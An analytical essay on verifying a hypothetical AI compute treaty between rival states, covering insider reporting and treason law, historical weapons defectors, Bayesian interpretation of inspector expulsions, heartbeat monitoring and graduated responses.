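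An information barrier that both sides accepted in peacetime may become intolerable in a war. It hides the details of what it measures, but its answer can be useful to an enemy. If it shows that 100,000 chips at one site are busy serving military users, an attacker learns that the site is worth bombing. The host may also wonder whether its enemy has since found a flaw in the barrier. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, he said that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and that it made no sense for Americans to ask to inspect such places now. An information barrier would not have resolved that complaint, because he objected to the visits themselves.

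States could agree beforehand to reduce reporting in wartime. The system might produce one monthly answer covering all declared sites, instead of a daily report from each, and a neutral embassy could pass it on. This answer would not reveal to an attacker where any site was or which sites were busy. It would also be much less useful to the verifying state, because 100,000 chips can finish a forbidden run in 29 days, before the next answer arrives. A monthly answer would come early enough only if most of the chips were already switched off or split into small pods when the crisis began.

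## Insider reports when disclosure counts as treason

People who work on a secret project can still talk about it when an information barrier limits what a device can reveal. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, wanted arms control to use their reports. Under a plan called "inspection by the people", a treaty would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, even violations by their own government. The inspectorate would protect them and help them move abroad. It would also send itself test letters from all over the country to check whether anyone was intercepting its mail.

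The plan relied on the amount of labour needed to build an arsenal. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any large country, and that each intercontinental missile took about 400,000 hours of work to build. A secret arsenal would therefore need 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour, and a single defector could expose it. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes a similar approach that looks for violations "in people, not in places".

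In a poll conducted in six countries for Melman's study, between 50% of people (in Britain) and 83% (in Japan) said they would report someone who was secretly making forbidden weapons. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, noticed that many people may not have taken "someone" to include their own government. This matters because reporting the state is much harder than reporting a neighbour. Khrushchev publicly accepted the idea of citizens reporting violations when a scientist suggested it to him in 1960, but it never became part of a superpower treaty.

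Melman also had doubts about relying on insiders. Weimar Germany and Jewish groups in Palestine had made arms in secret with the help of many people who believed in the cause. A government that terrorised its population could keep people quiet whatever they believed, so Melman expected inspectors in the Soviet bloc to get little help from the public.

### Who would know about a forbidden training run

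In 2023 and 2024, AI developers still published lists of the people behind their models. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists left out many others who might notice a secret project, such as the people who build a data centre, guard it, supply its chips or pay its bills. Defeating the monitoring equipment would involve still more people. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, so a verifying state could perhaps identify the leading ones and give them a chance to talk.

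Insiders are especially valuable when there is little to see from outside. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Satellites would not find a laboratory that small. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways of detecting secret projects.

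A treaty could make it easier for insiders to talk. Baker and colleagues suggest an arrangement along these lines:

1. The host regularly sends employees, including those with nothing to report, to a nearby office that the verifying state guards.
2. Every visit lasts the same time, so the host can't tell who said something.
3. The employee reads the host's declarations about their own work, on a screen that nobody else can see, and tells the verifying state whether they are true.
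4. The two sides agree on the questions in advance. The employee may describe a violation but may not hand over models, data or code.

The agreed questions protect the host as well, because its employees can tell it if the verifying state starts fishing for secrets.

Interviews can also expose people who don't mean to reveal anything, since colleagues who have agreed to lie may contradict each other. Scher would also use polygraphs to prompt further investigation, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

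Paying insiders might also encourage them to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues admit that between rival states, such payments may look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a host might keep its project small and choose staff for their loyalty.

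### The chance that nobody talks

Suppose n people know about a violation and each has a probability p of reporting it, whatever the others do. The probability that nobody reports it is

(1 − p)^n

With 200 people and a 1% chance each, that is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The table gives the probability of silence for other numbers.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | 1% chance | 5% chance |
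|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | Below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |

The chance of a report also depends on how long the project lasts. If the 1% is each person's chance of reporting within a year, the probability that all 200 stay silent through the 29-day training run in the earlier examples is 85%. A long preparation period would give them more time to talk.

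The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to report, but people in a secret programme don't. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its illegal biological weapons programme. If 30,000 of them had each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the probability that nobody would report it would have been about 1 in 10^131. Yet no senior insider reached the West for about 15 years.

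Vetting is one reason. Suppose 10 of the 200 people each have an 18% chance of reporting, while the other 190 each have a 0.1% chance. The average is still 1%, and the probability that nobody reports is about 11%. If the security service identifies those ten and replaces them with people like the other 190, that probability rises to 82%.

Loyalty and fear also affect everyone at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole staff is too patriotic or too frightened to talk, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is again 1%, but the probability that nobody reports is now 51%. Adding another 800 people would barely lower it.

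Many of the staff may also not know they are breaking a treaty. An electrician at a secret data centre sees racks of chips, which look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or predicting the weather. If managers tell only 20 of the 200 staff what the chips are for, and each of those 20 has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports is 82%.

AI is likely to shrink the group further. The leading companies are automating much of their engineering and research, so contributor lists from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how many people a secret project would need now. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project needs computing power but hardly any human experts. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including senior officials and the staff who build and maintain data centres. But the officials would have ordered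 the violation, and the maintenance staff might not recognise it.

Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers", systems trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training or leave it out. Anyone who did this work could report it, but the government might need to trust only a few people to do it.

### Espionage and treason law

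Someone who reports a violation to a rival state is usually committing a serious crime at home. In the United States it would probably not be treason, which the Constitution limits to making war on the country or helping its enemies. But under the Espionage Act, giving defence information to a foreign government, with reason to believe that it will help that government, can lead to life in prison or, in some cases, death. Giving such information to an international body could still bring up to ten years in prison, because another section of the Act covers disclosure to anyone not entitled to receive it.

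American law protects a company's trade secrets separately. Stealing them to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. A 2016 law lets employees report a suspected crime by disclosing trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer, but not to foreign officials.

Chinese and Russian law make it even harder for insiders to report legally to an international inspectorate. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law covers anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organisation or person outside the country. The maximum penalty is normally life imprisonment, but Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm is especially grave. Under Article 275 of Russia's Criminal Code, treason includes passing state secrets to a foreign state or an international organisation, and the maximum penalty has been life imprisonment since 2023. A newer Russian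 offence, confidential cooperation with a foreign or international organisation against Russia's security, carries up to eight years in prison.

Recent AI whistleblower laws don't solve this problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to their company, the state attorney general or federal authorities. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect reports to employers, federal agencies and Congress. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because whistleblowers can report to EU bodies as well as national ones. But the EU's whistleblower rules don't override national protections for classified information, and the AI Act exempts military systems.

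None of the three would protect an engineer who told a rival government or a treaty inspectorate about a secret training run. According to Scher and colleagues, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection agreements also don't protect informants from retaliation by their own governments.

### Four insiders

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a laboratory in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In October 1989, on a work trip to Paris, he contacted the British embassy and defected. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was developing biological weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague, on about ten times the scale the West had suspected. The Soviet Union had helped draft the treaty that had banned such weapons since 1975. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four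 sites in January 1991. President Yeltsin admitted the programme the following year.

In 1991 and 1992, Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a state institute in Moscow, revealed in the Russian press that his institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while Moscow was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The work had begun about twenty years earlier. The security service arrested him in October 1992 and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets, but they dropped the case in March 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad. His warning had little effect on the treaty. Its members added these agents to the list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

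Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs of the site to the Sunday Times in 1986. Experts concluded that Israel, which had probably built its first nuclear weapon about two decades earlier, could have made 100 to 200 of them. Days before the story appeared, an Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, although he had gone to a newspaper and not to a foreign government. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a violation of it.

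Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995, four years after United Nations inspectors started work in Iraq. The Iraqi government, afraid of what he would reveal, led the inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of weapons documents. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days. In 2002 American officials cited his defection as proof of Iraqi deception but omitted his statement that the weapons had been destroyed.

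Three of these reports came roughly 15 to 30 years after the work began, which would be much too late for a training run that takes a month. They still gave other governments information that satellites had not provided. In Kamel's case, Iraq feared what he might say and handed over more evidence than he did. Four cases are too few to estimate how often insiders talk, especially since nobody can count the secret programmes that no insider exposed.

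### Making reports lawful

Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every member to make reporting violations a right and a duty under its own law, so that a report to the inspectorate would no longer be treason. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers some of this protection. It forbids retaliation against informants and their families, cancels any confidentiality contract that would silence them, and makes mistreating them a violation in itself.

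A host could still ignore or repeal such a law. But it would then be breaking a public promise, and foreign governments might notice a repeal or a trial sooner than they would notice a secret data centre.

A right to report is better than a duty to report. Portnoy expected people caught between contradictory government policies to do nothing, and a duty would make their silence a crime, as disclosure already is.

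Who receives the reports also matters. A neutral body would look less like an enemy intelligence service, but after the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq, a host might reasonably fear that the body's office would become a place to recruit spies. Under the draft agreement, the technical body must protect informants' identities but also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the report would go to Beijing, where officials might work out from its details who had written it. The treaty should let the technical body withhold such reports from the accused state.

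False reports are harder to prevent. Some people would be mistaken, and rewards might tempt others to invent violations. Rotblat feared that a government planning to cheat might send in hoaxes until nobody took reports seriously, so he wanted the inspectorate to disregard anonymous reports. But anonymity may be an informant's only protection. It would be better to treat anonymous reports as a reason to look more closely, but never as enough to justify an accusation.

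Portnoy thought the inspectorate could cope with the number of reports. The European Commission of Human Rights had received more than 4,600 complaints since 1953 and rejected about 95% of them without involving the governments concerned. Portnoy's procedure would have sent each report to the rival state to check against its own intelligence. That would give the rival military secrets unrelated to the treaty, so a neutral staff should remove those secrets first.

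### Refuge, and what happens when inspectors leave

The United States has taken in people with secret knowledge. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to Soviet weapons scientists and other high-technology experts. The draft agreement would require its members to offer asylum and safe-conduct documents. But informants would have to leave their country first, and Portnoy doubted that anyone could guarantee their journey, or deliver a reward, if a hostile government opposed it.

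In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. By late January 2003 the inspectors had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, and none would talk without an Iraqi official present. A few agreed later. Iraq turned out to have no hidden stockpiles, so the refusals were a sign of fear.

At stage 1, protected visits to the office can continue under the agreed rules. If the host closes the office along with the inspections at stage 2, the visits end and anyone who made one may be in danger, because the host knows who visited even if it doesn't know who talked. Sending all the relevant staff to the office would make the list of visitors less useful for identifying informants, though a frightened government might still punish people on suspicion alone.

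After that, the verifying state depends mainly on people who can leave the country, as Pasechnik and Kamel did. A host that expects this can stop its experts from travelling or keep their families in the country. If war begins at stage 4, reporting to the other side could be treason even under the narrow American definition.

A verifying state should offer refuge at every stage to anyone who reaches it. It should not urge people to report through channels it can no longer protect, because they could be killed for a report that might arrive after the model is finished. The best time to hear from insiders is while inspectors are still in the country and can visit a suspected site the same week.

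## Loss of access as a warning signal

When a host expels inspectors or cuts a data link, the verifying state loses a source of evidence, but the decision to end access is also evidence of a possible violation. That evidence is stronger if a state that was complying would rarely make the same decision.

### Calculating the chance of a violation

Suppose the verifying state thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is violating the treaty. It estimates that a violator would expel inspectors 50% of the time and a compliant state 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such hosts, 50 of the 100 violators would expel their inspectors, and so would 45 of the 900 compliant hosts. An expulsion therefore raises the estimated chance of a violation from 10% to 50/95, or about 53%.

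If relations are very hostile, a compliant state might expel inspectors 40% of the time, because it fears spies or wants to retaliate for an insult. Then 360 compliant states expel inspectors, along with the same 50 violators. The chance that a state that expels inspectors is a violator is now 50/410, or about 12%, so the expulsion hardly changes the estimate.

This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule:

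chance of violation = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is the estimate before the expulsion, a is the chance that a violator expels inspectors, and b is the chance that a compliant state does. In the table, p is always 10%.

| Relations | a | b | Chance of violation after an expulsion | Chance if the inspectors stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |
| Hostile | 50% | 40% | 12% | 8% |
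| Hostile, with violators also readier to expel | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |

For a given p, the chance of a violation after an expulsion depends only on the ratio of a to b, which is 10 in the first row and 1.25 in the second. An expulsion is therefore a strong warning when relations are good and a weak one in a crisis, when the verifying state most needs a warning.

Hostility may also raise p, since a government that expects a war has more reason to want a forbidden model. If the verifying state has already raised its estimate of p to 30% for that reason, an expulsion in the second row raises the estimate only to 35%, so most of the state's worry should come from what it knew before the expulsion.

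All these percentages are judgements, because there have been too few expulsions to measure them. They also cover only violations already under way. A host that was complying when it expelled the inspectors can start cheating the next day, and with 100,000 chips it could finish a forbidden run in 29 days.

### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Nyongbyon under a deal with the United States, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes how the freeze ended. In October 2002 the United States said North Korean officials had admitted to a separate uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the country with fuel oil suspended deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras, and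 on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement. On 14 April 2009 North Korea told them to leave again, out of anger at the Security Council's criticism of a missile launch, according to the Associated Press (2009). They left two days later, and North Korea carried out its second nuclear test 39 days after that, on 25 May.

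North Korea conducted nuclear tests after both expulsions, but it had also announced its plans. In 2002 it said that the inspectors were no longer needed and that it was pressing ahead with building nuclear facilities (Dawn, *N.Korea to expel UN nuclear inspectors*, 2002). In 2009 it told the inspectors that it would reactivate all its facilities and reprocess spent fuel, which yields plutonium (IAEA, 2009). These statements could be interpreted without Bayes' rule, which is more useful when a host gives an innocent reason for ending access or gives no reason at all.

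North Korea was also under unusually strong suspicion, because the IAEA had considered it non-compliant since 1993. The 39 days in 2009 don't show how fast a state can build a bomb after expelling inspectors, because North Korea had already tested one in 2006.

### Iraq after 1998

Iraq stopped cooperating with United Nations inspectors in the autumn of 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for using force under an AI treaty. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles, and neither did the American-led survey team after the 2003 invasion.

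The agencies had other evidence, much of it wrong, but many people also reasoned that a government with nothing to hide would have let the inspectors in. In the formula, they set b close to zero. Saddam Hussein had a reason to refuse besides his fear of being overthrown. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his keeping inspectors out.

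Four years without inspectors gave Iraq an opportunity to rebuild its weapons, and it was reasonable to raise the estimate somewhat for that, but the opportunity was not evidence that Iraq had rebuilt them.

### Iran since 2021

In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. Some cameras stayed on, but Iran kept the recordings. That September it agreed to continue some of the monitoring, and Western powers dropped a planned IAEA resolution against it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. When the IAEA's board did pass a critical resolution in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras. But the IAEA was still regularly inspecting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in November 2024 (IAEA, 2024).

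Other governments could infer a great deal about Iran's declared enrichment plants, where inspectors measured the uranium themselves, but very little about the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. Iran cut access during disputes over sanctions and criticism, and it had the same reasons to do so whether or not it was equipping a secret plant, so the cuts were weak evidence that one existed. They would still have made a secret plant easier to equip.

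In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

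Access recovered a little and then shrank again. By November 2025 inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA (2025)). Another war began on 28 February 2026, and strikes hit nuclear facilities again (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, the only inspections were at the Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). In early December Iran's nuclear chief said the agency had no inspectors in the country (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)).

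The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". They say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out, and that the UN nuclear agency lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium a year and a half ago. Iran replies that monitoring can't proceed while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

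Iran's argument is self-serving, but it weakens the inference. A government that had moved its uranium would want to hide the location from the countries that had bombed it, whether it planned to build a weapon or only to keep the uranium as a bargaining chip. Iran's refusal is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme. The IAEA accordingly calls its lack of information a serious proliferation concern, which is different from finding that Iran is building a bomb. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That debate bears more directly on Iran's intentions, though it does not show that Iran has decided to leave.

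If a verifying state bombs a host state or threatens to, even a compliant host has a reason to keep inspectors out, so the verifying state can learn much less from a refusal. The same would be true if a state threatened to bomb its rival's data centres.

### Treating refusal as a violation

A treaty can make expulsion a clearer warning by giving states that have nothing to hide a reason to let inspectors stay. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to do this. The parties can presume that any state refusing to cooperate is hiding a substantive violation, or they can define the refusal as a procedural violation. The second is safer because nobody has to guess what the host is hiding.

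A precedent dates from February 1993, when the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after being kept out of two suspected nuclear-waste sites. North Korea refused. On 1 April the agency's board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, without first having to prove that it had hidden any plutonium.

Suppose a similar rule in an AI treaty reduced a compliant state's chance of expelling inspectors in a crisis from 40% to 10%. A violator has more to hide, so its chance might fall only from 50% to 40%. If the estimated probability that the state was violating the treaty had been 10%, an expulsion would raise it to 31% with the rule, compared with 12% without it.

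The rule does little if nobody asks for inspections. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any facility, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever requested one. Demanding such an inspection amounts to an accusation. Frequent visits to randomly chosen sites would avoid this problem, because the host could hardly take a random choice as an insult and would find it harder to justify a refusal.

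### Heartbeat messages and grace periods

If a sensor reports only when it detects something wrong, the verifying state can't tell a quiet day from a broken sensor. A heartbeat message solves this. It is a short signed message that the device sends at fixed times, even when it has nothing to report:

1. The device takes the latest value from a public source of random numbers, which shows that it did not prepare the message earlier.
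2. It adds a serial number and the condition of its seals.
3. It signs the message and sends it.

If a monitoring device's regular message, or heartbeat, fails to arrive, the verifying state knows at once that something has changed. For example, outsiders could see when Russian stations in the test-ban network went silent in 2019. A heartbeat that does arrive shows only that the device, or someone with its key, is still sending messages.

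Most missing messages will have innocent causes. If ordinary faults stop one hourly message in a hundred, a device will miss about 88 a year. If the faults were independent, it would miss three in a row less than once a century. But faults are often linked. For example, a digger that cuts a cable can stop every message from a site for days.

A treaty therefore needs a grace period, an agreed time for repairs before silence counts as a violation. In three days, 100,000 chips could complete about a tenth of a run of 10^26 operations, which may be an acceptable risk. Ten outages of that length would allow the whole run, so the treaty should also limit the total length of outages in a year. Under the draft agreement's limit of 10^24, the same chips could finish a forbidden run in seven hours. Few repair crews could promise to restore the link that quickly, so the host would have to hand over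 readings stored during the outage or switch the chips off until the link worked again.

A host that plans to cheat might let its link become unreliable months in advance, so that the final outage looks like another fault. The treaty could require a second link as soon as outages exceeded an agreed rate, without anyone having to prove that the host caused them.

### Separate channels and a way back

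If all monitoring data leave a site through one cable, a single fault or order can stop them. An accident is much less likely to stop a landline, a satellite link and deliveries to a neutral embassy at the same time. The host would have to stop each one separately, and the verifying state could ask for an explanation each time.

If a violator is twice as likely as a compliant state to cut each channel, three separate decisions to cut a channel would raise the estimated probability of a violation from 10% to 47%. But if the host closes all three with one order after a quarrel, the closures count as a single piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise only to 18%, not 47%.

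When verification uses separate channels, a host state can also protest by cutting a minor one and leaving the others in place. Iran did this in 2022, when it removed cameras but let inspectors keep visiting its enrichment plants. An AI treaty could deliberately include one or two channels that the verifying state can do without.

After a break, even a compliant host may hesitate to restore access, because doing so could look like surrender or lead to a penalty. The IAEA has told Iran that the agency could resume its work at short notice, and has encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". An AI treaty could prepare for the return of access by giving neutral technicians standing visas and keeping spare equipment nearby. It could also waive the penalty for a host that reconnects within two weeks and passes a recount of its chips.

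The host's response to such an offer would also be new evidence. Suppose a compliant host would accept it 80% of the time and a violator 20%. In the hostile example, a refusal would raise the estimated probability of a violation from 12% to 36%, and an acceptance would lower it to 3%. This works only if a compliant host can accept safely, and a country expecting air strikes may not believe it can.

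### The danger of automatic responses

Shutting down a country's chips automatically when a heartbeat goes missing would be reckless, even though a forbidden run can be short and leave little time to respond. Scher and colleagues mention, as an option they left out of their draft agreement, that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips. If a missing heartbeat triggered such a switch, a storm, a software fault or a third country's saboteurs could destroy data centres that hospitals depend on, and a government that feared this might attack first.

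Let q be the chance of a violation, M the harm that a response would prevent if there is one, and F the harm it would do if there isn't. Responding makes sense if

q × M > (1 − q) × F

If there is a 12% chance that a state that has gone silent is cheating, a response is justified only when the harm of missing a violation is more than seven times the harm of acting against a compliant state. At 53%, the harm of missing a violation can be slightly smaller than the harm of acting against a compliant state. Asking for an explanation does almost no harm, so it makes sense after any silence. Bombing a compliant nuclear power could start a war, so justifying it would take far more than silence.

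Researchers have given the choice of response less attention than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the point where someone detects a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps for ambiguous evidence:

1. Ask the host for clarification.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows.
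4. Demand that the host switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. Threaten or impose a partial penalty.

The fourth step could be very expensive for the host, but it is reversible, and satellites could help check that the host had complied.

The draft agreement gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. In five days, 100,000 chips could do about 17% of a run of 10^26 operations, so there would still be time to act. The agreement allows force only as a last resort and on "credible evidence", but its list of definitions omits that phrase. A treaty should state that silence alone does not count as credible evidence.

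The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was designed to make nuclear retaliation possible if an attack killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions, such as seismic shocks and flashes of light, as well as lost communications, and left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Automatic responses to a missing heartbeat signal are acceptable only if they are slow and reversible, like the expiry of a weekly chip licence.

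### Cheating while inspectors are present

If a treaty punishes expulsion heavily, a violator has a reason to keep the inspectors and cheat where they aren't looking. Suppose the penalty reduces a violator's chance of expelling them from 50% to 10%, while a compliant state's chance stays at 5%. If the estimated probability that a state is cheating starts at 10%, an expulsion then raises it only to 18%. If the inspectors stay, it falls only to 9.5%, so their presence is hardly reassuring.

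Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that older nuclear safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. North Korea's alleged enrichment programme also dates from when inspectors were at Nyongbyon. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

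But inspections in North Korea were useful even while it cheated elsewhere. Its plutonium plants stayed frozen for eight years, and it tested a bomb less than four years after expelling the inspectors. A treaty achieves a great deal if it forces a cheating state to use a smaller, slower site.

For AI, the value of keeping inspectors in place depends on the compute threshold. A cheating state that can't use its 100,000 declared chips might have 1,000 hidden ones. Those would take about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, but only 29 days for one of 10^24. Inspectors are therefore very useful for enforcing a high limit. With a low limit, the verifying state must put much more of its effort into finding hidden sites, even while relations are good.

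A lawful way to leave the treaty would also make states less tempted to cheat. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, particularly because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. A state that gives notice of withdrawal also warns its rival much more clearly than one that expels the inspectors but stays in the treaty. The treaty should therefore set harsher penalties for expelling inspectors than for withdrawing.
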